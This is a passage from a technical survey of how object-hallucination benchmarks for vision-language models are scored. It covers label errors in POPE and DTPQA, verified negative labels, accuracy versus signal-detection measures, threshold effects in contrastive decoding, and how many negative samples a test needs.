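The models that fell had answered "yes" more often. Half the original labels were "yes", but only about 43% were after the correction, so models that readily answered "yes" had benefited from the wrong labels. The first eleven models' original scores were also within 1.3 points of each other, so small changes could reorder them. InternVL2.5-78B rose mainly because its recall increased from 83.1% to 93.4%, as many of its recorded misses had been correct or defensible "no" answers.

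Wrong labels can account for most of the errors POPE records for strong systems. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a method that answers some questions after a single view of the image and processes the others further. The original labels marked 234 of its single-view answers wrong. Of these, 137 are correct under the new labels, 41 are dropped as ambiguous, and 56 are still wrong. The share of label errors is probably higher here than across all questions, because the method tries to stop after one view only when its answer is reliable. The 137 include both wrong "yes" labels and wrong "no" labels.

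### People against the labels in a driving test

In DTPQA, the driving benchmark, people seemed to give more false alarms than small VLMs. Theodoridis and colleagues asked 23 people to answer 62 items each, one drawn at random for every combination of question and distance, counting negative samples as one more distance. On real photographs labelled as containing nobody, the participants were wrong 13.0% of the time, both when asked whether there were any people and when asked how many. The nine small VLMs were wrong on 0% to 4.5% of the negative samples for the first question.

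Theodoridis and colleagues think the labels are the most likely cause. The annotators of nuScenes, the source of the photographs, often did not label very distant pedestrians, even ones a careful viewer can see. A participant who noticed such a pedestrian and answered "Yes" was marked wrong, while a model that overlooked the pedestrian was marked correct. The participants correspond to model A above, and the model to model B.

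The evidence is thin, however. The 13.0% is three answers out of 23, because each participant answered one such item per question, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3% to 34%. If participants saw everything and never imagined anyone, the share of mislabelled negative samples would lie in that range.

Participants may also have made these errors through carelessness. They made no errors on the simulated negative samples, which is some evidence against this, but those images show an empty road and are easier to judge than a cluttered street. Relabelling the photographs would settle the matter more directly than testing more people, and the benchmark has only 200 real negative samples for each of the two questions.

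### Verified absence

A dataset can record absence as a label that people have checked. LVIS does this for a limited number of images per kind of object. Gupta and colleagues draw images at random from those in which nobody has marked the object, and ask up to five annotators whether it appears. They reject the image if any annotator says yes. They continue until the verified images for that kind of object amount to 1% of the dataset. They also mix in items with known answers to monitor the annotators.

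If a detector reports an object in an image that is in neither the verified negative set for that object nor the set known to contain it, the report is not scored. Developers cannot exploit this because they do not know which kinds of object will be scored in which test images. Similarly, extra detections of an object do not count as false alarms in images where annotators knew they had marked only some of its instances, as often happens with crowds.

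One percent of 164,000 images is 1,640 images per kind of object, which requires up to 8,200 judgements. For 1,000 kinds, the total is up to 8.2 million, plus the judgements on rejected images. Judging every kind once in every image would take twenty times as many and would check each absence only once.

Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues (2018) faced a larger version of the problem in *The Open Images Dataset V4*, which has 9.2 million images and 19,794 classes. They used image classifiers to propose labels and then asked people whether each proposed class was in the image. A rejected proposal becomes a verified negative label. Any class that nobody checked counts as unknown, not absent. The test images have an average of 8.8 verified positive labels and 4.5 verified negative ones, so nearly all the 19,794 classes are unknown for any given image. The training images have 14.4 million verified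 negative labels.

LVIS starts from random images, so most of its verified absences should be easy negatives. For the Open Images test set, Kuznetsova and colleagues asked people to check only the labels that a classifier had proposed with confidence above 0.5. Every verified negative label there is a false positive from that classifier, so these are hard negatives, much like the images DASH finds by searching for a model's mistakes.

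### Several annotators

The number of annotators matters less than the rule for combining their answers. Suppose that 5% of the candidate images contain the object, that each annotator independently overlooks it half the time, and that nobody reports an object that is absent. If one "yes" out of five rejects an image, as in LVIS, an image with the object gets through only when all five annotators overlook it:

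$$0.5^5 \approx 0.03$$

The mislabelled share then falls from 5% to about 0.16%. If a majority of the five decides instead, half of the mislabelled images remain and the share falls only to about 2.6%.

Open Images decides labels by majority vote, with seven annotators for crowdsourced work and three when trained staff check difficult classes. A single trained annotator decides the easy classes, which include all 600 classes with bounding boxes. These rules help little when a pedestrian is so distant that nearly everyone overlooks them, because the annotators' errors are then not independent.

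Strict rules also shrink the test set. If each annotator wrongly says "yes" to 2% of the images without the object, the LVIS rule discards nearly 10% of those images. The losses will be greatest among images containing something that resembles the object, so the rule tends to remove hard negatives along with the mislabelled ones. Removing ambiguous questions has a similar effect. The corrected POPE keeps between 2,684 and 2,774 of the 3,000 questions in each set, and the adversarial set loses the most.

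### Simulated scenes

In a simulated scene, a program places and records every object, so no annotator can overlook one. But simulated scenes are less realistic. DTPQA's simulated roads contain nothing but the object in question, and a model that raises few false alarms on an empty road may still raise many on a busy street.

Answers can be wrong even when a benchmark has a complete record of the scene. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generated questions about images from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. Each scene comes with a list of every object's colour, size, material and shape. A program filled in question templates and computed the answers from these lists. A validity check was meant to ensure, among other things, that each negative question named a kind of object that was absent. A later audit compared all the answers with the lists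 and found that 21 of the 150 answers about whether an object existed (14%) contradicted the scene.

The 14% cannot serve as *m* in the formula because Wang and colleagues do not say how many of the 21 answers were "no". The errors must have come from the program that wrote the questions and answers, and the validity check did not catch them. Other types of question had other faults. For example, 70 of the 150 spatial-relation questions referred to an object that the description did not uniquely identify. None of the 150 counting questions had a fault.

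Wang and colleagues removed all the faulty items, which left 129 questions about existence. The scene lists were complete, so a program could check all 600 questions in the four categories, whereas two people had to look through 500 photographs to check POPE.

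## How answers are scored, and why accuracy on negatives is not enough

A model that ignores the image and always answers "no" gets every negative sample right. On a yes/no test with equal numbers of positive and negative samples, its overall accuracy is 50%, the same as that of a model that always answers "yes".

On POPE's adversarial questions, MultiModal-GPT always answered "yes", and LLaVA did so 99.1% of the time. Li and colleagues report an F1 score of 66.98 for LLaVA, 0.3 points above the score for always answering "yes". LLaVA correctly answered "no" for only about 25 of the 1,500 absent objects.

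### Scores built from four counts

The usual scores all come from the numbers of hits (TP, for "true positives"), misses (FN), false alarms (FP) and correct rejections (TN). With *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate:

$$H = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{\text{all answers}} \qquad \text{Balanced accuracy} = \frac{H + (1-F)}{2}$$

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

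$$\text{"Yes" rate} = \frac{TP+FP}{\text{all answers}}$$

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is the correlation between the model's answers and the correct ones, and ranges from −1 to 1. The table shows the scores these formulas give for the two models that never use the image and for two invented models, P and Q, on a test where half the samples are negative.

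| | Always "yes" | Always "no" | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 100% | 0% | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 100% | 0% | 30% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 50% | undefined | 75% | 87.5% |
| F1 | 66.7 | 0 | 81.8 | 77.8 |
| MCC | 0 (by convention) | 0 (by convention) | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| "Yes" rate | 100% | 0% | 60% | 40% |

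P gives three times as many false alarms as Q, and Q has three times as many misses as P. Accuracy adds the two kinds of error together, so it is the same for P and Q. Balanced accuracy corrects for unequal numbers of positive and negative samples, but it also adds the errors together. MCC is zero for the two models that never use the image, so it is better than F1 for identifying them, but it can't distinguish P from Q either.

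Precision, like CHAIR_i, does not count misses, and it depends on the share of negative samples in the test. F1 does not count correct rejections, so always answering "yes" scores 66.7 and always answering "no" scores 0. P's F1 is four points higher than Q's, although P reports absent objects more often.

The "yes" rate is informative when compared with the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". *HallusionBench* (2023) subtracts that share from the "yes" rate, which gives +10 points for P and −10 for Q. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) uses the same gap for evenly split tests and calls it Prediction Balance Offset. *HallusionBench* also reports the share of wrong answers that are "yes", which is 75% for P and 25% for Q. Both measures describe only response bias, so a model that answers by flipping a coin has a gap of zero and half its errors are "yes".

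Accuracy *A* and the "yes" rate *Y* do, however, determine both error rates when the test is evenly split:

$$H = A + Y - \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad F = Y - A + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This is useful because many papers report *A* and *Y* but not *F*. For instance, *To See or To Please* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-32B had an accuracy of 81.5% and a "yes" rate of 51.5% on a sample of POPE's adversarial questions. If half of those questions were negative samples, the model's hit rate was 83% and its false-alarm rate was 20%.

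### Signal detection theory

P and Q may perceive equally well and differ only in how much evidence it takes for them to answer "yes". Psychologists had the same problem when they studied people listening for faint tones, since a listener can report more tones by hearing better or by being readier to report one. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which follows the account Green and Swets published in 1966, describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence, measured as a single quantity, exceeds a threshold.

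The evidence that an object is present varies from item to item. It is higher on average when the object is there, but the distributions for present and absent objects overlap, which causes errors. *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (2013) explains that a false alarm occurs when the evidence from an item without the stimulus exceeds the threshold, and a miss occurs when the evidence from an item with the stimulus falls short of it.

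The standard version assumes two normal distributions with the same spread. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) writes it out for a memory test, and the same equations apply to objects in images. The evidence has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of *d′*/2 when the object is present and −*d′*/2 when it is absent. The observer answers "yes" if the evidence exceeds *c*. Then

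$$H = \Phi\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right) \qquad F = \Phi\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. Writing *z* for the inverse of Φ and solving for the two unknowns gives

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

Discriminability, *d′*, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. Response bias, *c*, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them, and a negative *c* indicates a bias towards answering "yes". P and Q both have a *d′* of 1.81, but *c* is −0.38 for P and +0.38 for Q.

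With no response bias, accuracy on an evenly split test is Φ(*d′*/2), which is 69% for a *d′* of 1, 84% for 2 and 93% for 3. A bias toward either "yes" or "no" lowers accuracy below these values. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses this scale to interpret VLMs' yes/no answers about whether two photographs show the same individual animal.

InstructBLIP's POPE results show what the calculation adds. The false-alarm rates below follow from its published recall and "yes" rate.

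| POPE questions | *H* | *F* | *z*(*H*) | *z*(*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.9% | 16.5% | 1.55 | −0.98 | 2.5 | −0.3 |
| Popular | 93.9% | 31.2% | 1.55 | −0.49 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Adversarial | 93.3% | 44.6% | 1.50 | −0.14 | 1.6 | −0.7 |

Discriminability falls by about a third from the random to the adversarial questions, because the tempting absent objects produce evidence closer to that of present ones. InstructBLIP's threshold stays about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean for present objects in both sets, as expected, since the model answers each question separately and without information about which set it came from. The value of *c* changes because the mean for absent objects moves, which shifts the midpoint from which *c* is measured. *c* can therefore compare two models on the same questions, but not one model's readiness to answer "yes" on different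 sets.

### How far the assumptions hold

The theory is useful only if a change in response bias does not change *d′*. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on language models that judged whether a text was written by AI. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved *c* towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly the same answer to every text, so *c* could not move. *d′* changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, and the change was statistically reliable in 28 comparisons. In the 14 comparisons without such one-sided answers, *c* always shifted reliably, while *d′* did so in three. The assumption is therefore a fair approximation for those judgements, though a difference of 0.1 in *d′* is too small to mean much.

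Equal spread is more doubtful for images. Positive samples range from a pedestrian filling the frame to one a few pixels high, so their evidence probably varies more than that of negative samples. Suppose the evidence has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for absent objects, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for present objects. With a threshold of 0, *H* is 90.9%, *F* is 50% and the formula gives a *d′* of 1.33. With a threshold of 2, *H* is 50%, *F* is 2.3% and *d′* is 2.0. The stricter threshold gives a higher *d′* even though the model's perception is the same in both cases.

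Rates of exactly 0% or 100% cause a different problem because they make *z* infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* replaces every rate *x*/*n* with (*x* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1). *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0% with 0.5/*n* and 100% with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*. Applying the first rule to MultiModal-GPT's adversarial answers gives a *d′* of 0 and a *c* of −3.4, which fits a model that always answers "yes".

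When the hit rate or false-alarm rate is close to 0 or 1, *d′* depends on very few answers. LLaVA's adversarial answers give a *d′* of about 0.8, which seems too high for an accuracy of 50.77%. It is that high because LLaVA missed only two of the 1,500 present objects, and six more misses would have halved it. The number of positive samples also affects *d′*. A model that finds every present object and has a false-alarm rate of 10% gets a *d′* of 3.9 with 100 positive samples and 4.6 with 1,000. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem in a memory experiment. Every model's hit rate was at the same ceiling, so *d′* and *c* both depended only on false alarms and could not separate discriminability from bias.

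### Threshold curves and single points

With a detector's confidence scores, the user can measure *H* and *F* at every threshold. Plotting *H* against *F* gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Suppose three images with a dog get scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three without one get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.75 gives two hits and no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.35 adds the third hit but also one false alarm.

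The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive sample scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Here the positive sample scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Scores unrelated to the presence of the object would give 0.5. Because the AUC does not depend on any one threshold, it summarizes discriminability well but does not measure the number of false alarms at the threshold in use.

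A VLM that answers with one word gives only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, which make a single point on its ROC curve. Many curves pass through that point, and the formula for *d′* picks one by assuming normal distributions with equal spread. Without this assumption, two models can be compared only if one has both more hits and fewer false alarms. If one has more hits but also more false alarms, the comparison depends on the rest of their curves, which nobody has measured.

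Anyone with access to the model's internals can get the rest of the curve. Before answering, the model computes a score for each possible next word, and the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" works like a detector's confidence. But reading those scores takes care. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, examined a shortcut that compares the scores for "yes" and "no" in lower case with no space in front. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a later version of LLaVA, always answered with a capitalised word with a space in front, so the shortcut compared the scores of two forms the model never used.

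| Reading of LLaVA-1.5-7B's adversarial answers | "Yes" rate | *H* | *F* | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 76.0% | 95.9% | 56.1% | 76.1 |
| All common spellings of "yes" and "no" | 45.2% | 78.3% | 12.1% | 82.2 |

The model's answers were identical in both rows, but the shortcut made it appear to lean strongly towards "yes" when it actually leaned slightly towards "no". The rows differ by 6.1 points in F1. Of the six papers surveyed by Jayakumar and Thilak, five reported smaller improvements than that on these questions for their methods. None of the six states how the answers were read, so nobody can tell whether the shortcut affected their results.

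### Methods that only move the threshold

A method that makes a model answer "no" more often reduces false alarms whether or not it improves perception. The table shows how InstructBLIP's adversarial result would change if its threshold moved while *d′* stayed at 1.6. Only the first row is a measured result.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured (*c* = −0.68) | 93.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
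| Raised to *c* = 0 | 79.3% | 20.7% | 79.3% |
| Raised to *c* = 0.68 | 55.4% | 6.7% | 74.4% |

In the last row, the method removes 85% of the false alarms without lowering accuracy, but the model now misses almost half of the objects that are present. Results on negative samples alone would not show these misses, so the method would look like a cure. In the middle row, accuracy even improves, because the original threshold was too low for an evenly split test.

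Lowering a model's threshold for reporting something can also look like progress. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) notes that on a building-damage test with many severe cases, flagging damage more readily can raise recall, accuracy and a version of F1 while discrimination stays the same or gets worse.

The main dispute over such effects concerns contrastive decoding, a family of methods for reducing hallucination without retraining. The model processes each question twice, the second time with something degraded so that it relies more on guesswork. The method then pushes the answer away from the result of the degraded run. If *m* is the "yes" score minus the "no" score in the normal run and *m*\* is the same difference in the degraded run, the new difference is

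$$m_{\text{new}} = m + \alpha\,(m - m^{*})$$

where α sets the strength. Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) degrades the image with noise, Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and Self-Introspective Decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative parts of the image.

These methods had raised scores on POPE. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) compared VCD and SID with two sham methods that are not designed to reduce hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table shows the paper's results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's random questions. The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracy and "yes" rate.

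| Method | Accuracy | "Yes" rate | *H* | *F* | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.75 |
| VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% | 2.46 |
| SID | 87.9% | 42.4% | 80.3% | 4.5% | 2.55 |
| Sham: added prompt | 87.6% | 40.2% | 77.8% | 2.6% | 2.71 |
| Sham: close calls become "yes" | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.8% | 4.6% | 2.67 |

VCD, a method for reducing hallucination, more than tripled the false-alarm rate. Accuracy rose because the untreated model tended to answer "no", so answering "yes" more often turned many misses into hits. A sham method raised accuracy even more. None of the four methods raised *d′*. On questions from another image collection, where the untreated model already answered "yes" 54.0% of the time, VCD lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0% and barely changed *d′* (from 1.77 to 1.74).

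In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) replaced the contrastive term with a single constant, which they added to the "yes"-minus-"no" difference on all 9,000 MSCOCO questions in POPE. A constant contains no information about any image, so it can only move the threshold. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 85.49% without any method, 85.04% with VCD or ICD, 85.89% with SID and 86.86% with the best constant. They chose that constant using the same questions they scored it on, which favours it slightly. They also replaced each method's adjustments with the average of those adjustments. Accuracy rose to 86.48% for VCD and 86.43% for SID, and fell by 0.11 points for ICD.

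Some of the reported gains come from how the model picks its answer. In many of the original comparisons, the model picked at random according to its probabilities instead of taking the most likely answer. In an example from Yin and colleagues, the model gives "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so random picking is wrong 8.8% of the time. Contrastive methods include a rule that discards improbable answers, and at VCD's usual setting it would discard this "Yes". On one adversarial set, the rule alone raised accuracy from 75.1% to 76.3%, compared with 76.4% for full VCD. It also raised *d′* from 1.37 to 1.45 by removing random errors. A higher *d′* is therefore evidence of better perception only if both runs pick their answers in the same way.

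The VCD, ICD and SID teams do not appear to have published a reply. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) partly defends this family of methods. It accepts that response bias can inflate scores, but finds that one method, AvisC, lowers both error rates. The *d′* values below are calculated from its results.

| Method | *H* | *F* | Accuracy | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% | 2.05 |
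| VCD | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% | 1.99 |
| ICD | 72.9% | 7.0% | 82.9% | 2.08 |
| SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% | 2.13 |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% | 2.18 |

On negative samples alone, ICD and AvisC are tied. Their hit rates show that ICD mostly made the model answer "no" more often, while AvisC found more of the present objects and still reduced false alarms. SID has the highest accuracy, but its false-alarm rate is worse than with no method at all. The criticism of VCD holds up well across the three studies. Yin and colleagues conclude more broadly that contrastive decoding does nothing about hallucination, which goes further than their evidence because they did not test AvisC. However, AvisC's advantage is small and rests here on one set of results.

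Liu, Deng and Zach (2025) report in *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* that their method raises accuracy by 4.82% on average and brings the "yes" rate 8.81% closer to the expected half. A change in the threshold for answering "yes" could produce both results, so these averages do not show that the model got better at telling present objects from absent ones.

*CAST* (2026) reports full counts for a method that steers the model's attention within the image. On POPE's popular questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's false alarms fell from 274 to 120 in 1,500 negative samples, while its hits fell from 1,360 to 1,277 in 1,500 positive ones. *d′* rose from 2.23 to 2.45. If *d′* had stayed at 2.23, the same drop in hits would have meant about 177 false alarms, so the change in threshold accounts for roughly 97 of the 154 avoided. It is uncertain whether the remaining 57 reflect better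 discrimination, because a stricter threshold can raise the measured *d′* when the spreads are unequal. In Yin and colleagues' test on the same POPE questions, the untreated model had a *d′* of 2.40, nearly as high as the treated model's in *CAST*, and a false-alarm rate of only 4.6%. The strong bias towards "yes" that *CAST* corrects may therefore come partly from how its baseline was prompted or how the answers were read.

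A benchmark can avoid yes/no bias by using a different question format. Chen and colleagues built 2,000 questions that each offer five objects, some present and some absent, and measured how a method changed the model's score for each object. They then subtracted the average change for the absent objects from the average change for the present ones. A method that raises every score equally gets zero, even if it would have made the model answer "yes" more often to yes/no questions.

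## How many negatives to include, and how they are balanced with positives

A test writer has to decide the ratio of negative to positive samples, what the two groups should have in common, and how many negatives to include. People call all of this "balance", but the decisions affect different things. The ratio changes what a given accuracy means. Matching the groups stops a model from getting answers right by using something other than the object. The number of negatives limits how low a false-alarm rate the test can establish.

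### The ratio

POPE has equal numbers of negative and positive samples, which Li and colleagues chose "for label balance". In one of the tests in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected VLM answers to try out a method that flags hallucinations. They took images from Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object, and asked about one kind that was present and three that were absent in each image, for a total of 9,000 questions. DTPQA's question about the presence of pedestrians has more positives than negatives, with six positives for each negative in simulation and about twelve in real photographs.

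If π is the prevalence, here the share of positive samples in the test, then

$$\text{Accuracy} = \pi H + (1-\pi)(1-F)$$

A model that always answers "no" has *H* = 0 and *F* = 0, so its accuracy is 1 − π. The table gives this accuracy for each test, along with the accuracy of two invented models. Model C has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Model D has a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

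| Test | Positive samples | Negative samples | Always "no" | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, each set | 1,500 | 1,500 | 50% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Pascal VOC test | 2,250 | 6,750 | 75% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| DTPQA, simulated | 1,080 | 180 | 14.3% | 91.1% | 96.9% |
| DTPQA, real | 2,381 | 200 | 7.7% | 90.6% | 97.4% |

C and D tie on POPE, but C is four points ahead on the Pascal VOC test and D is almost seven points ahead on DTPQA's real photographs, although neither model has changed. Hit rates and false-alarm rates do not depend on the ratio, so readers can calculate accuracy for any ratio if a paper reports the two rates separately. If it reports only accuracy, the test's ratio fixes the relative weight of misses and false alarms, often without anyone intending it.

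An uneven ratio can also make different methods look alike. In another test, Wen and colleagues compared seven ways of flagging hallucinated objects in captions written by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The methods' accuracies all fell between 86.6% and 87.6%, but their areas under the ROC curve ranged from 63.6% to 82.6%. The accuracies were probably so close because about 87% of the objects in the captions were in the images, in which case a method that never flagged anything would also score about 87%.

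Theodoridis and colleagues partly offset DTPQA's uneven numbers of items by averaging the accuracies at each distance instead of pooling all the items. If the negative samples count as a seventh group beside the six distances, a model that always answers "no" scores one seventh, or 14.3%, on the real photographs as well. In the counting question, "Zero" is the right answer to 180 of 4,500 simulated items (4.0%) and 200 of 3,599 real ones (5.6%). If accuracy were pooled within each set, a model that counted perfectly but never answered "Zero" would score 96.0% on the simulated items and 94.4% on the real ones.

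### Matching the two groups

Ideally, a negative sample differs from a positive one only in that the object is missing. Any other consistent difference gives a model a way to answer correctly without perceiving the object. The simplest such difference is how often each answer is correct, which a model can learn in training.

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, found a severe imbalance in DriveLM-nuScenes, a set of questions about driving scenes. Some of its multiple-choice questions ask whether a vehicle is going ahead, turning left or turning right, and "Going ahead" is the right answer to most of them in both the training and the test data. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned DriveLM-Agent, a VLM for driving, on the training questions, and it scored 95.6% with the images. It still scored 90.7% when they replaced its visual features with zeros, which left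 it only the text of the question. With black images in place of the real ones it scored 64.9%, perhaps because a black image is an unusual input that changes the answers.

These questions are not about absent objects, but the same thing can happen with presence questions. A model fine-tuned on data in which 92% of the answers are "yes" can learn to say "yes", and it will then score well on a test with the same proportions. Running the model without images is an easy way to check for this. If it still does well, it can infer the answers from the questions or from the proportions of the answers.

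Xie and colleagues selected 200 frames for their benchmark, DriveBench, to balance the answers more evenly. In the questions about what the camera car will do next, the share of answers with the car going straight fell from 78.6% to a little over half. They kept it the most common answer because it is the most common on real roads. Balancing the answers did not make every model depend on the images. GPT-4o scored 35.4 on the perception questions with images and 36.5 without, while Qwen2-VL-72B's score fell from 30.1 to 17.7 without them. Another language model scored the answers using a rubric, so GPT-4o may have earned some points for plausible explanations.

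POPE asks its positive and negative questions about the same images, so the scene, lighting and picture quality are the same for both. But the two groups differ in the objects they name. In the popular set, the negatives name only the most frequent kinds of object, while the positives can name any labelled kind. A question about a toaster, one of the rarest kinds, therefore always has the answer "Yes" in that set, and a model fine-tuned on similar questions could learn to give that answer from the name alone. DASH-B uses the same objects in both groups but different photographs. Asking about an object before and after editing it out of a photograph matches both the object and the scene.

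A simulator can produce matching pictures with and without an object, with no need for editing. For DTPQA's simulated part, Theodoridis and colleagues wrote a program that loads a map, picks a time of day and weather at random, and puts a car with a camera on the road. It then places a pedestrian at one distance, takes a picture, deletes the pedestrian and repeats this at the next distance. All pictures from one scene share the same light and background. There are 180 negatives and 180 positives at each distance, which would fit every scene also supplying one picture of the empty road.

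Researchers can't photograph a real street scene again with only the pedestrian removed, so the negatives in DTPQA's real part show different streets from the positives. The positives are front-camera frames in which the nuScenes annotators marked exactly one person, fully visible. Streets without people may also be wider, darker or further from shops, so a model could do fairly well by judging whether a street looks like a place where people walk. The counting question has a more definite mismatch. Theodoridis and colleagues reused front-camera frames for the answers "Zero" and "One", but collected the rarer scenes with two or three people from all six cameras on the car. Any picture from a side or rear camera therefore shows two or three people. A model tested without further training can't exploit this pattern, but a model fine-tuned on the data could learn it, and Theodoridis and colleagues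 suggest fine-tuning as one use for the dataset.

DTPQA balances the answers among its positives separately at each distance. For example, the question about where a person is standing has 396 real photographs at 30 metres, with 132 each for sidewalk, crosswalk and road. Without this balancing, a model that tended to answer "sidewalk" could appear more accurate at distances where sidewalks were more common.

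Negative samples cannot be balanced by distance, because distance is measured from the camera to the object and an absent object has none. The annotation file leaves the entry empty. A model has a separate hit rate for each distance but only one false-alarm rate. Suppose it finds 95% of pedestrians at 10 metres and 60% at 50 metres, and gives false alarms on 2% of streets without pedestrians. Its balanced accuracy is 96.5% at 10 metres and 79% at 50, and the whole decline comes from misses. A test writer who wants to know whether small, distant shapes cause false alarms has to look for negatives that contain them, such as a street with a narrow post 50 metres away.

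### The number of negatives and the rule of three

A model that makes no errors on the negative samples may still have a false-alarm rate above zero. If its true rate is *F* and the samples are independent, the probability that it makes no errors on *n* of them is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one for which this probability is 5%:

$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad F = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

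This is the rule of three. *Confidence Intervals for Stochastic Arithmetic* (2018) explains that the three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments* (2017) describes the same reasoning in animal facilities, where staff test some animals and accept that a disease is rare if none of them has it. The usual formula for a margin of error doesn't help when there are no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned medical researchers in 1983 against concluding from zero observed events that there is no risk.

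DTPQA has 200 real negatives for its presence question, so a model with a perfect score on them could still have a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. At ten frames a second, an hour of video has 36,000 frames. If nobody appeared in any of them, a model with that rate would raise false alarms in about 540.

| Negatives, all answered correctly | Upper limit on *F* (95% confidence) | Frames with a false alarm per hour, at most |
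|---|---|---|
| 180 | 1.7% | 600 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 540 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 72 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 36 |
| 108,000 | 0.003% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one test in 20 would produce no false alarms. A few errors do not make the estimate much more precise. For example, two false alarms in 200 negatives give a measured rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 3.6%.

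The hourly figures also count each frame separately, although neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A poster of a person might stay in view for three seconds, and a model that mistakes it for a pedestrian could give 30 false alarms in a row. The 540 frames could come from 18 such episodes or from 540 isolated errors. Software that ignores anything reported in only one frame would remove the isolated errors but not the false alarms caused by the poster.

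Test items can depend on each other in the same way. If a test has *m* negatives from each scene, and the correlation between errors in the same scene is ρ, then *n* negatives carry roughly as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 200 negatives taken four to a scene and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 80, and the upper limit after a perfect score rises from 1.5% to about 3.8%. POPE asks three negative questions about each image, so its 1,500 negatives in each set are worth somewhat less than 1,500 independent ones. Wen and colleagues dealt with a related problem when they divided their caption data into training and test sets. They kept all the objects from one image in the same set, so that no test item came from an image already used in training.

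The number of positive samples matters too, especially when a benchmark divides them into groups. DTPQA's presence question has 660 real positives at 30 metres but only 31 at 5 metres. For a model with a true hit rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 3 points at 30 metres and 14 points at 5 metres.

When the total number of items is fixed, more negatives mean fewer positives. Suppose a test has room for 1,000 items and its writer expects a model like C. With 500 of each, the 95% interval would run from about 1.0% to 3.6% for the false-alarm rate and from 87% to 92% for the hit rate. With 800 negatives and 200 positives, it would run from 1.1% to 3.2% for the false-alarm rate and from 85% to 94% for the hit rate. An equal split is thus a reasonable default, but a team that mainly wants to prove a very low false-alarm rate needs many more negatives than positives.

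### From the test to actual use

The test writer chooses the prevalence in a test, but in use it depends on the surroundings. This has a large effect on precision, the share of the model's reports that are correct. Out of *N* images, π*N* contain the object, and the model reports it in π*HN* of these. The other (1 − π)*N* do not contain it, and the model reports it in (1 − π)*FN* of them. Dividing the correct reports by all reports gives

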